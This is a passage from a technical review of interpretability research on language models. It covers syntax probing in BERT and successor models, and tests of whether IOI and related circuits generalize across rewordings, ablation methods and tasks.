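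Distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained another probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, as *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) describes. Distances also leave out the type of link, such as subject or object. The Polar Probe from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds both direction and type.

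Hewitt and Manning recovered dependencies from BERT's vectors, and they reconstructed tree depth best from layers 6 to 9 of the 12-layer version. Another group could not extract full trees from BERT's attention heads, even when they supplied the root of each tree. But Rogers and her co-authors point out that probes of this kind test for trees that linguists drew, and training on those trees adds some knowledge to the probe. A method with no trained parts also found syntactic structure in BERT, but it did not closely resemble the linguists' annotations.

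### An uneven record

The other findings in the 2020 survey do not show that BERT has mastered grammar. BERT predicts verbs that agree with their subjects, even in meaningless sentences and across distracting clauses. One of its attention heads can resolve coreference about as well as a rule-based system. Yet in one study its predictions stayed the same when the researcher shuffled the words of a sentence, cut it short or deleted its subject and object. In another, swapping names for others changed 85 per cent of its answers on a coreference task.

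Rogers and her co-authors considered two explanations for BERT's insensitivity to damaged sentences. Its knowledge of syntax might be incomplete, or it might not need that knowledge for its tasks. They thought the second more likely, because extra training on parsing made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks. If so, a probe could recover a good parse tree that plays little part in what the model does.

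### What 337 articles add up to

Graichen and colleagues collected 337 articles up to the end of July 2025 and sorted their 3,074 separate results into 11 categories of syntactic phenomena. The coverage is lopsided, with English included in 91 per cent of the articles and the only language in 69 per cent. BERT alone accounts for 30 per cent of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58 per cent. Researchers have studied agreement, parts of speech and sentence structure far more than binding, negation or filler-gap dependencies.

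BLiMP gives the most comparable scores. Models average 72 per cent on it, where guessing would give 50. Their median accuracy is above 85 per cent on every kind of agreement, but below 75 per cent on several phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, including binding, quantifiers and negative polarity items. For example, whether a sentence allows the negative polarity item "ever" depends partly on what the sentence means. Ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can supply) is an exception, since several models match or beat people on it, but BLiMP tests only a few cases of ellipsis, and these may be easy.

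The review also ranks the models separately on each BLiMP phenomenon and compares the rankings. Their average correlation is 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Only the ranking for quantifiers is an outlier. The review takes the correlation as a sign of general syntactic ability. This is a good argument for breadth, because a study of one phenomenon could not have revealed the correlation. However, a larger model trained on more text might do better on every phenomenon without having any shared mechanism for grammar.

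The evidence is less clear outside the benchmarks. The reviewers combined accuracy scores from 76 studies and 113 languages in one statistical model. Accuracy on agreement was 11 percentage points above average, though a single study supplied 77 per cent of those scores. Accuracy on negation and polarity items was 9 points below average, as was accuracy on argument structure. Binding and filler-gap dependencies were indistinguishable from the average, so the results only partly confirm the weakness where syntax meets meaning.

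Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 per cent report finding syntactic information, as do 79 per cent of the 140 papers that the review classes as mechanistic, meaning that they investigate a model's internal workings. Some of these findings probably reflect journals' and researchers' preference for positive results. A more serious concern is that probes succeed about equally often on every phenomenon, although the models' behaviour varies a good deal. If probing success measured how well a model handles a construction, probes should succeed less often on constructions that the model handles worse.

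Only 19 per cent of the work uses interventional methods, such as ablation and patching. The review gives this figure in its discussion of all methods, and it seems to cover the whole literature, including studies that only test behaviour, although the review doesn't state the denominator. It is not the share of interventional work among the 140 mechanistic papers.

### One direction for many kinds of error

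Li and Kim (2026) make an unusually strong claim for breadth in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, that models represent grammaticality itself. For each of 25 models, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, they averaged the final-token vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's vector space. They classify a new sentence as grammatical if its vector lies on the grammatical side.

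The direction fitted to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook worked on 13.4 per cent of the 67 BLiMP sets in the smallest model and 94.0 per cent in the largest. To count as working, it had to beat a direction fitted to shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. Directions fitted to single BLiMP sets worked on other sets in 56 per cent of cases on average, and most of the cases tested paired two different phenomena.

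There is convincing evidence that the direction measures more than probability. Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable too, so Li and Kim fitted the direction to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

However, the classifiers averaged only 66.6 per cent accuracy on English, even in the five models with the strongest signal. Li and Kim also did not test whether the models use the direction. On some BLiMP sets, the direction separated the sentences better than the model's own probabilities in nearly all models, while on others the probabilities did better. They conclude that grammatical information in a model's vectors does not necessarily reach its output.

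### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) had already tested this link for parse trees in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They checked whether models whose vectors yield better trees also do better on BLiMP. The team included Manning, who had helped invent the structural probe.

The researchers used 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). They trained the structural probe on each model, along with a variant of it that has more dimensions and a dependency probe, which predicts which word each word depends on. The training sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. The researchers chose the best layer for the structural probe and for the dependency probe, and reused the structural probe's layer for its variant. They then parsed the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP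 pair.

A better model might have better vectors of every kind, which would raise both scores even if syntax played no role. To control for this, the team trained another probe to predict the distance between two words in an older set of word vectors, which reflect word meaning but not context. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech so that the probe could not pick up grammatical categories indirectly.

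They fitted a straight line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

For the structural probe, β₁ was 0.133, so a model scoring 10 points higher on the probe would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The relation was not statistically significant (p = 0.117) and accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in BLiMP scores between models. The variant gave nearly the same result, and the probe for word dependence had a slope of zero. With only 32 models, the test could easily have missed a modest relation, but a probe score is clearly a poor guide to a model's BLiMP score.

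Separate tests of 13 phenomena found a significant relation only for the agreement of words like "themselves" with the nouns they refer to, and only with two of the three syntax probes. Agarwal and colleagues do not trust even this result, because isolated correlations can arise by chance. The control probe, whose training had nothing to do with syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, such as "broke" as opposed to "broken".

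The team also tested whether the structural probe found the particular link that matters for a grammatical choice. For example, a model choosing between "disgust" and "disgusts" in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" should benefit from representing the link between "casseroles" and the verb. The test used two difficult BLiMP sets on subject–verb agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60 per cent of the time, which is about how often two fair coin tosses match.

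Finally, they compared the trees for pairs that a model got right with those for pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had significantly better trees for the correct pairs in at least five models.

These results undermine the assumption that a model with a more accurate probe has a better command of grammar. They do not prove that the trees are useless to the models. A model may be able to pick the grammatical sentence in many BLiMP pairs without a full parse, and the team did not test the effect of changing the vectors.

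### Removing the information

Researchers already had doubts about probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. A sufficiently complex probe can learn a task by itself, so its success may reveal little about the model. Researchers responded with simpler probes and better baselines. Some may also have turned to other methods. In the collection that Graichen and colleagues assembled, probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov published an influential critique.

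Simpler probes cannot show whether a model uses the information they find. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2020 to test this by removing a property from the model's vectors and measuring how the model's performance changes. The method works like ablation, except that the researcher removes a kind of information instead of a component. Rogers and her co-authors report that it showed that word prediction relies on part-of-speech information.

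The result can also be negative, as when Hanna and colleagues removed the order of the years in the greater-than study. A probe would have detected that order whether or not the model used it.

This is a good reply to the charge that broad studies can only find correlations, because researchers can repeat the test for any property they can label. But removing one property may damage others that overlap with it, and a drop in performance shows that the model needs the information but not how the model uses it. The effects may also fail to generalize. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy erased information that a probe had identified. The erasure could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects were not robust across models or probes.

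### How broad BERTology was

Much of BERTology's breadth comes from adding up many narrow studies, and circuit research is not uniformly narrow. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 62 per cent of the articles study one category of syntactic phenomena and 24 per cent study two. An article on one category may still cover several constructions, because a category can be wide (ellipsis and filler-gap dependencies together form one). Only 42 of the 337 articles use a benchmark, and 29 of those use BLiMP. The 2020 survey also includes studies only on polarity items or the scope of negation. Even Tenney and colleagues, who covered eight kinds of information, examined only BERT.

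The older work also used causal methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many early studies of individual neurons checked their findings with causal interventions, and that by 2019 researchers had both causal and correlational evidence connecting attention heads with syntax. Later circuit studies of subject–verb agreement and causal comparisons of different constructions brought the two traditions closer still.

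## Does a circuit hold when the same task is worded differently?

If a small task reveals a real mechanism, as those who favor narrow targets argue, its circuit should still work when the same problem is worded differently. Those who favor broad targets can point to much of the research on grammar, which suggests that success on one type of sentence reveals little about other types. In that case, the circuit may explain only the templates that researchers found it on. Since 2024, several groups have tested this, mostly with IOI.

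### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small makes more errors when an inserted sentence repeats the name "Mary", but they tested only the full model on those prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tested the circuit. They generated 200 ordinary IOI prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and two altered sets of 200 each. In the first altered set, a remark such as "Mary was happy" comes between the two halves of the prompt, so "Mary" appears twice. The second set also adds a sentence such as "Mary sat on a bench", so the name appears three times.

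The right answer is always "Mary". If "Mary" appears twice, crossing out repeated names removes both names and leaves no answer. If "Mary" appears three times, Nainani and colleagues expect this method to give "John", because "Mary" is the most repeated name.

They measured the average logit difference in the full model and in the published circuit:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit divided by model |
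|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions make the task harder for the full model, though on average it still prefers "Mary". They have much less effect on the circuit, which has more than twice the logit difference of the model it is meant to explain.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. Only "John" recurs in the original prompts, so the only path into the published circuit's duplicate-token heads starts at the second "John". Researchers score the circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages, including whatever the second "Mary" would have sent to those heads. The circuit can then detect only that "John" recurs, so it suppresses "John" and gets the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject.

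In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", whereas in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to get the answer right.

The researchers then repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find out how the full model handles them. They found the same 26 heads and no new ones. They counted 110 edges in the original circuit. A second "Mary" requires 10 more, which carry the information that "Mary" recurs, and a third requires another 10. The edge overlap with the original circuit is therefore 110/120 (0.92) for two occurrences and 110/130 (0.85) for three. These larger circuits account for 0.77 and 0.79 of the model's logit difference, respectively.

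So the model uses the same heads for the new wording, but not the same algorithm. This is fairly good news for research on narrow tasks, because researchers hope to find the same heads and functions elsewhere. But the study does not fully explain how the model chooses which of two repeated names to suppress. Head 2.2 seems to be involved, since it favours whichever name came first and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

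### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Nainani and colleagues changed the original sentence only by adding to it. Rai and colleagues tried many more kinds of change and used an algorithm to find a separate circuit for each variant. They studied GPT-2 small and two models about 60 times as large, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Besides IOI, they studied addition ("10 + 50 ="), sequence completion, and entity binding. In sequence completion, a list of names repeats and the model must supply the next one. In entity binding, the prompt lists which box each object is in and the model must name the object in a given box. If the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". Some of their 32 variants change a task's complexity, for example by using three people instead of two. Others change the syntax, such as the order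 of the names, or the subject matter, for example by replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The passive version of IOI, "John was given a drink by", also changes Mary's role. She is still the answer, but she is now the giver instead of the recipient.

For each variant, the algorithm estimates how much every edge affects the answer to each of 600 prompts. It averages the estimates over the prompts and keeps the top 5 per cent of edges, which is about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. The researchers then scored each circuit on 200 new prompts of its own variant and on prompts of other variants that differ from it in one respect. To test whether the circuit for variant i transfers to variant j, they calculated

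shortfall = f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

where f is faithfulness. Both terms use the same prompts, so the comparison is between two circuits and not between an easy variant and a hard one.

Some shortfall will arise by chance, because 200 prompts are only a sample. To estimate how much, the researchers drew two random samples of test prompts for each variant, scored the variant's circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They did this 2,000 times and set the variant's noise threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences. The median threshold was 0.056, and the highest was 0.219. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' thresholds.

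Two entity-binding variants in Qwen both list eight objects in eight boxes, from "The fan is in box E" to "the egg is in box V", but one asks about the first box and the other about the eighth. On the eighth-box prompts, the eighth-box circuit scores 0.93 and the first-box circuit scores 0.27, a shortfall of 0.66, so the first-box circuit clearly fails to transfer. On the first-box prompts, the first-box circuit scores 0.80 and the eighth-box circuit scores 1.22, so the eighth-box circuit does transfer. (The paper's text gives the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.93, but its full table has 0.80.) The first-box circuit still scores 0.68 when the question is about the seventh box, so most of its drop occurs between the seventh box and the eighth.

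Each pair of variants gives two such tests. Over all models, the results were:

| Task | Variants | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 7 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. Entity binding supplies about three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. IOI does worse than average, with 3 of 21 pairs transferring both ways, 14 one way and 4 neither way. In GPT-2 small, the model with the published IOI circuit, none of the seven IOI pairs transfers both ways. Sequence completion always transfers, so changing the prompts does not always change the circuit.

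### How serious the failures are

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that transfer neither way as their best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. Three of these pairs make the same change, from names to letters, in three different models. The letter prompts introduce "Person X" and "Person Y" and end with "Person X gave a drink to Person". In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scores 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scores 0.60 on the name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Both shortfalls are well above the threshold of 0.04, and the edge overlap between the two circuits is only 0.30.

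This result also holds with a different discovery method. The main method estimates each edge's effect from gradients, which is fast but approximate. A slower method, practical only on GPT-2 small, ablates every edge in turn. With the slower method, the names circuit scores 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scores 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the names circuit.

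Changing the names to letters also adds a repeated word, however. "Person" now comes before every letter and ends the prompt. A model could therefore find the candidate letters by checking what followed "Person" earlier, as induction heads do, which isn't possible with the original sentence. The failure may show the effect of this repetition more than a difference between names and letters.

Some of the other failures are weaker. On prompts about the third of eight boxes, Qwen's third-box circuit scores 1.08 and its eighth-box circuit scores 0.96. The test counts this as a failed transfer because 0.96 is lower by more than the threshold. But 0.96 is closer to 1, so the transferred circuit matches the full model better. If the test had measured distance from 1, this pair would have transferred in one direction, leaving six pairs that fail in both directions instead of seven. The same flaw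 can hide failures. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, nearly twice the full model's effect, and the test counts that as a success.

The 86 one-way pairs are the hardest to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. Their scores are also consistent with the algorithm having found a better circuit for some variants than for others. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" scores 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found for those sentences scores 0.52. On sentences with three people, the first circuit scores 0.68, while the circuit found for those sentences scores 0.56. If another variant's circuit scores higher than a variant's own, the variant's own circuit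 was probably a poor one, so its failure on other variants is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

At least one of these one-way results depends on the discovery method. In GPT-2 small, the circuit that the fast method finds for sentences with an extra clause ("Mary was talking on the phone") does not transfer to ordinary IOI sentences, but with the slower method, circuits transfer in both directions.

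Edge overlap doesn't settle the question either. The median overlap is 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. When the researchers split the prompts of a single variant into halves and found a circuit for each half, the overlap was 0.58, so an overlap of 0.55 between two variants is about what the method would give if nothing had changed. This also suggests that the noise threshold is too low, because it accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of the 600 prompts used to find the circuit, which clearly also matters.

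### One circuit with two mechanisms

Circuit discovery normally averages over all the prompts in a dataset and returns one circuit, so it would not show if half the prompts used one mechanism and half another. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from two of their tasks. In Llama, they found one circuit from addition prompts, one from entity-binding prompts, and one from an even mixture, each with 5 per cent of the edges.

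| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits do not work on each other's prompts. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks works on both, and it scores higher on entity binding than the dedicated circuit. Of its edges, 55 per cent are only in the entity-binding circuit, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 28 per cent in both and 2 per cent in neither. The algorithm combined two mechanisms and did not find a new one that covers both tasks.

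GPT-2 small is an even clearer case. Its circuit for sequence completion scores −0.47 on IOI, while the circuit from an even mixture of prompts from the two tasks scores 0.63 on both. Even when only 30 per cent of the prompts are IOI, the mixed circuit's IOI score is 88 per cent of the dedicated IOI circuit's.

A cruder version of the discovery method reproduced the effect in only seven of nine combinations of tasks and models. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only addition.

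These experiments weaken the common inference that a faithful circuit is the mechanism for a task, because faithfulness can be high even when two mechanisms have been averaged together. The IOI study averaged over 15 templates and both orders of the names, so its circuit may also combine more than one mechanism.

### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. They use the same estimates of each edge's effect but do not average them straight away. For each prompt, they take the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total estimated effect. A standard clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar sets, and the usual discovery method finds one circuit per group.

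On a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, three with only sequence-completion prompts and four with only IOI prompts. The IOI groups partly matched the variants, with one group for prompts with three people and another for prompts with two.

Separating variants of a single task is a harder test of the grouping. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transfer in neither direction, the grouping put all the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant. Random grouping would give 50 per cent. In four of the seven cases, the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants, and a fifth showed weaker specialization. Random groups also showed a boundary in two cases, so the grouping has a modest advantage. For the other 129 pairs, it was not consistently better than a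 random split.

The method therefore works best where the transfer test had already found the largest differences. Within a task, the researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic criterion split these smaller datasets too finely. Someone studying a new dataset would not know the right number, and would also have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common, which may be hard to describe. The results support treating the groups only as hypotheses to test, which is how Rai and colleagues present them.

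### The same heads with different signals

One could take this idea further by finding a circuit for every individual prompt, as Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They examine why each attention head attends where it does, without ablating components or writing corrupted prompts.

A head's attention from position d to position s depends on a score, which they calculate from the two positions' vectors, x(d) and x(s), and a matrix that is fixed for that head. Any matrix can be split into pairs of directions, u and v, each pair with a strength σ. The score is then a sum over these pairs:

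score = Σ σ × (x(d) · u) × (v · x(s))

A term is large and positive if the vector at d points along u and the vector at s points along v. Each vector is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so every term can be divided among those components. A "signal" is one component's contribution along one direction. The method removes signals, most important first, until the head's attention to that position falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the process is repeated for the earlier heads that produced them.

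Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits in this way for 15 wordings, each with the names in both orders, and grouped the prompts by how many signals their circuits shared. In GPT-2 small, the prompts split cleanly by name order, with "Mary and John ... John gave" in one group and "John and Mary ... John gave" in the other, whatever the rest of the sentence was. In Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, the prompts formed many small groups based on wording.

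Both of GPT-2's groups use name-mover head 9.9, but the signals that reach it differ sharply. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name is the second one. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 adds the matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the signals match. When the correct name comes first, this label would not fit, and the signals seem to reflect more general cues about repeated structure.

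A language model wrote these labels after reading passages in which each signal was strong, and the researchers consider them only suggestive. They tested whether each label fitted such passages better than random ones, and 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small passed, compared with 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The grouping by name order is better evidence because it does not depend on the labels.

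The results fit those of Nainani and colleagues, who also found that GPT-2 small keeps the same heads and changes what feeds into them. The results also fit one of the transfer tests. On prompts with the right name second, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found on prompts with the right name first scores 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on prompts with the right name second. Wang and colleagues used both orders together, so this difference would not have shown up in their published circuit.

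Franco and colleagues then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran it on mGPT, a multilingual model. The components were again largely the same across languages, but many signals were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the others. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and linguistic distance was 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry, with slightly lower figures in Gemma. These correlations are imprecise because four languages make only six pairs. The grouping by name order is more striking, because two English prompts with different name orders can differ more in their circuits than an English prompt and its French translation.

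### How much depends on the ablation method

Most of these results rest on faithfulness scores, and Miller and colleagues argue that such scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. They list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into whole heads or into the separate inputs of each head
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or longer paths
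- what to put in place of the missing activation
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared earlier circuit studies, including those on IOI and greater-than, and found that no two had made the same six choices. Lower faithfulness in one paper than in another may therefore have nothing to do with how the prompts were worded.

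The published circuit scored 2.59 on one set of altered IOI prompts because the test ablated every path that the circuit did not specify, including the one from the repeated "Mary". A test that kept the circuit's heads intact at every token position would have left that path open, and the score would probably have been much closer to 1. The finding that the model reuses all 26 heads is more reliable, because it comes from patching the full model on the new prompts and not from the circuit's score. It still depends on path patching and on a judgement about which effects are large enough to count.

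The objection is weaker against the transfer tests, because Rai and colleagues used the same ablation for every variant and compared two circuits on the same prompts. But they replaced activations only with values from corrupted prompts, and using averages or zeros instead could change how many pairs pass. The scores also depend on the discovery method. With the cruder one, six of the seven IOI circuits in GPT-2 small scored below 0.3 on their own prompts, and one scored −0.85. The count of 43, 86 and 7 is therefore best read as the result of one reasonable procedure. The transfer failure between names and letters in GPT-2 small is better supported, since it appeared with two discovery methods, though both used the same kind of corrupted prompt.

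Franco and colleagues avoid most of the six choices because they do not score circuits by ablating everything else. Instead, they have to choose a threshold for attention, which they set by a rule of thumb. Their method also does not trace what caused a feed-forward layer to send a signal, so it leaves out part of the computation.

### The conflicting scores for GPT-2 small

A circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is worth testing on new wordings only if the model can do the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small cannot, which contradicts the earlier work.

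| Study | Measure | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | right name ranked above the wrong one | 99.3 per cent |
| Rai and colleagues | accuracy, right name first / second | 98.8 / 99.6 per cent |
| Xu | right name ranked above the wrong one | 57 per cent |
| Xu | right name is the most probable token | 13 per cent |

Part of the gap is due to the measures, because a model can rank the right name above the wrong one and still rank another word, such as "the", above both. Xu found this in OLMoE, a larger model that ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.6 per cent of prompts but made it the top choice in only 58.6 per cent. The figure of 13 per cent should therefore not be compared with 99.3 per cent. A fairer comparison is the 79.7 per cent rate of correct answers in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, though that study may also have counted differently.

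The measures cannot explain the 57 per cent, since Wang and colleagues also compared the two names, and guessing would give 50. Xu's 500 prompts are not unusual either. They follow the pattern "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with both orders of the names. Xu does not state which copy of GPT-2 small produced the scores. Xu chose words that are each a single token for the three larger models in the study, but does not mention checking this for GPT-2. A different copy of the model or names split into several tokens could lower the score, but there is no direct evidence for either, so the cause remains unknown.

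The higher figure has more support. Rai and colleagues obtained it with their own prompts, and Nainani and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.48, close to the 3.56 in the original study. A model that ranked the names correctly only 57 per cent of the time would be unlikely to produce averages this high.

Xu's main findings concern three models other than GPT-2, each with about a billion active parameters, that rank the right name above the wrong one almost every time. Xu ablated several classes of head in each model and measured how often the right name remained the top choice. In Pythia 1B, ablating the previous-token heads caused the largest drop, 82 percentage points. The largest drop came from ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B (32 points) and the name-movers in OLMoE (18 points). Ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads raised its score by 26 points. The prompts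 were the same for all three models, so even a circuit that held under every rewording in one model might not describe how another model does the task. Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so it is unclear whether the differences come from the models' design and training data or would also appear between two copies trained in the same way.

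## Are the parts of one circuit reused in other tasks?

A circuit for an unimportant task could still be worth studying if its parts do similar work in other tasks. This is the main reply to the charge that circuit research is too narrow. If a model used separate parts for every task, the full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) calls this the most pessimistic case and uses IOI to test it.

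People who say that a model reuses a circuit may mean any of three things. They may mean overlap, where the same heads appear in two circuits, or shared function, where those heads do the same thing in both tasks. They may also mean that one circuit can perform the other's task, which researchers measure as cross-task faithfulness. One of these claims can be true without all three being true. Two circuits could contain the same heads but connect them differently, so that neither could perform the other's task. A large circuit might perform another task simply because it includes so much of the model.

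### The Colored Objects task

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects, a task that looks nothing like IOI but seemed to need a similar strategy. Each prompt lists three things, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks what colour one of them is. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts from 17 kinds of object and eight colours. For the corrupted prompts, they kept the list and asked about a different object.

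GPT-2 small did badly on this task, so the study used GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

The first step was to repeat the IOI analysis in the larger model, GPT-2 medium. This found the same classes of head, with one difference. GPT-2 medium's negative name-mover, head 19.1, lowers the logit of the repeated name instead of the correct one, so it helps the model choose the correct name.

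They then used path patching to work backwards from the colour answers, and found three steps:

- Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the "pencil" in the question has occurred before.
- Three "content gatherer" heads carry information about the question to the final position.
- Mover heads, mostly the same ones that copy names in IOI, copy "blue" into the output.

To check the middle step, the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about chance level for three colours. When they did the same to three randomly chosen heads from those layers, accuracy was 49.9 per cent.

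When the researchers kept the 2 per cent of heads with the largest effects at each stage, the two circuits had 32 distinct heads between them, and 25 of these (78 per cent) were in both. Only the IOI circuit uses the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover, and only the Colored Objects circuit uses the three content gatherers. The mover heads therefore receive a signal about which word to ignore in IOI and which word to copy in Colored Objects.

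Circuits in this model do not overlap automatically. Of the 18 components in its greater-than circuit, only 3 are also in the IOI circuit. Of the 16 that it uses to name a country's capital, 4 are in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, all of them mover heads. (These shares are not strictly comparable with the 78 per cent, because they divide by the size of one circuit and count MLPs as well as heads.)

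### Redirecting the unused heads

The S-inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects prompts but do not help. These prompts have no repeated name to determine what the heads suppress, so the heads spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. The negative mover attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing nothing.

Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, without changing the model's weights.

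| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6 per cent |
| Negative mover only | 78.1 per cent |
| Three S-inhibition heads only | 81.5 per cent |
| All four | 93.7 per cent |

The intervention caused no new errors. But the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong when they intervened on the heads, so the model did not solve the task by itself. The gain from the negative mover is also almost guaranteed, because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

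The result for the S-inhibition heads is more informative, since they work mainly through other heads. If they affect the mover heads as they do in IOI, redirecting them should make the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours did fall, by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is good evidence that the S-inhibition heads steer the mover heads for colours as well as names.

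The experiment is therefore evidence that the two circuits overlap and that several classes of head have the same function in both. But the IOI circuit probably cannot do Colored Objects, because it lacks the content gatherers, and the model does little better than chance when those heads cannot read the question.

### When overlap and cross-task faithfulness disagree

Cross-task faithfulness is the usual faithfulness score, except that the circuit comes from one task and all the prompts, clean and corrupted, come from another. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 small for every pair of nine tasks, and divided each score by that of the second task's own circuit:

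cross-task faithfulness = f(circuit A on task B) / f(circuit B on task B)

One of their tasks is to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". Another, hypernymy, is to complete "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". The circuits for these two tasks have a node overlap (like edge overlap, but counting components) of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit scores 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scores only 0.2 on hypernymy. Node overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both scores. Two greater-than variants, one about prices and one about number sequences, have a similar node overlap of 0.64, yet each circuit does well on the other's prompts.

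The hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, which probably explains why it does moderately well on several tasks. Overlap also counts every shared edge equally, although some matter more than others. Hanna and colleagues point to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which is often crucial, while many other edges hardly matter.

Across all the pairs, node overlap and cross-task faithfulness are strongly correlated (0.86). Much of this correlation comes from easy cases, where circuits with almost no nodes in common fail on each other's tasks and near-identical circuits succeed. Overlap predicts faithfulness poorly for the interesting pairs in between.

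Different heads can also have a common effect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to repeat material from the prompt. Searches on different relations between words selected different sets of heads, but these sets shared a component whose effect transferred across relations.

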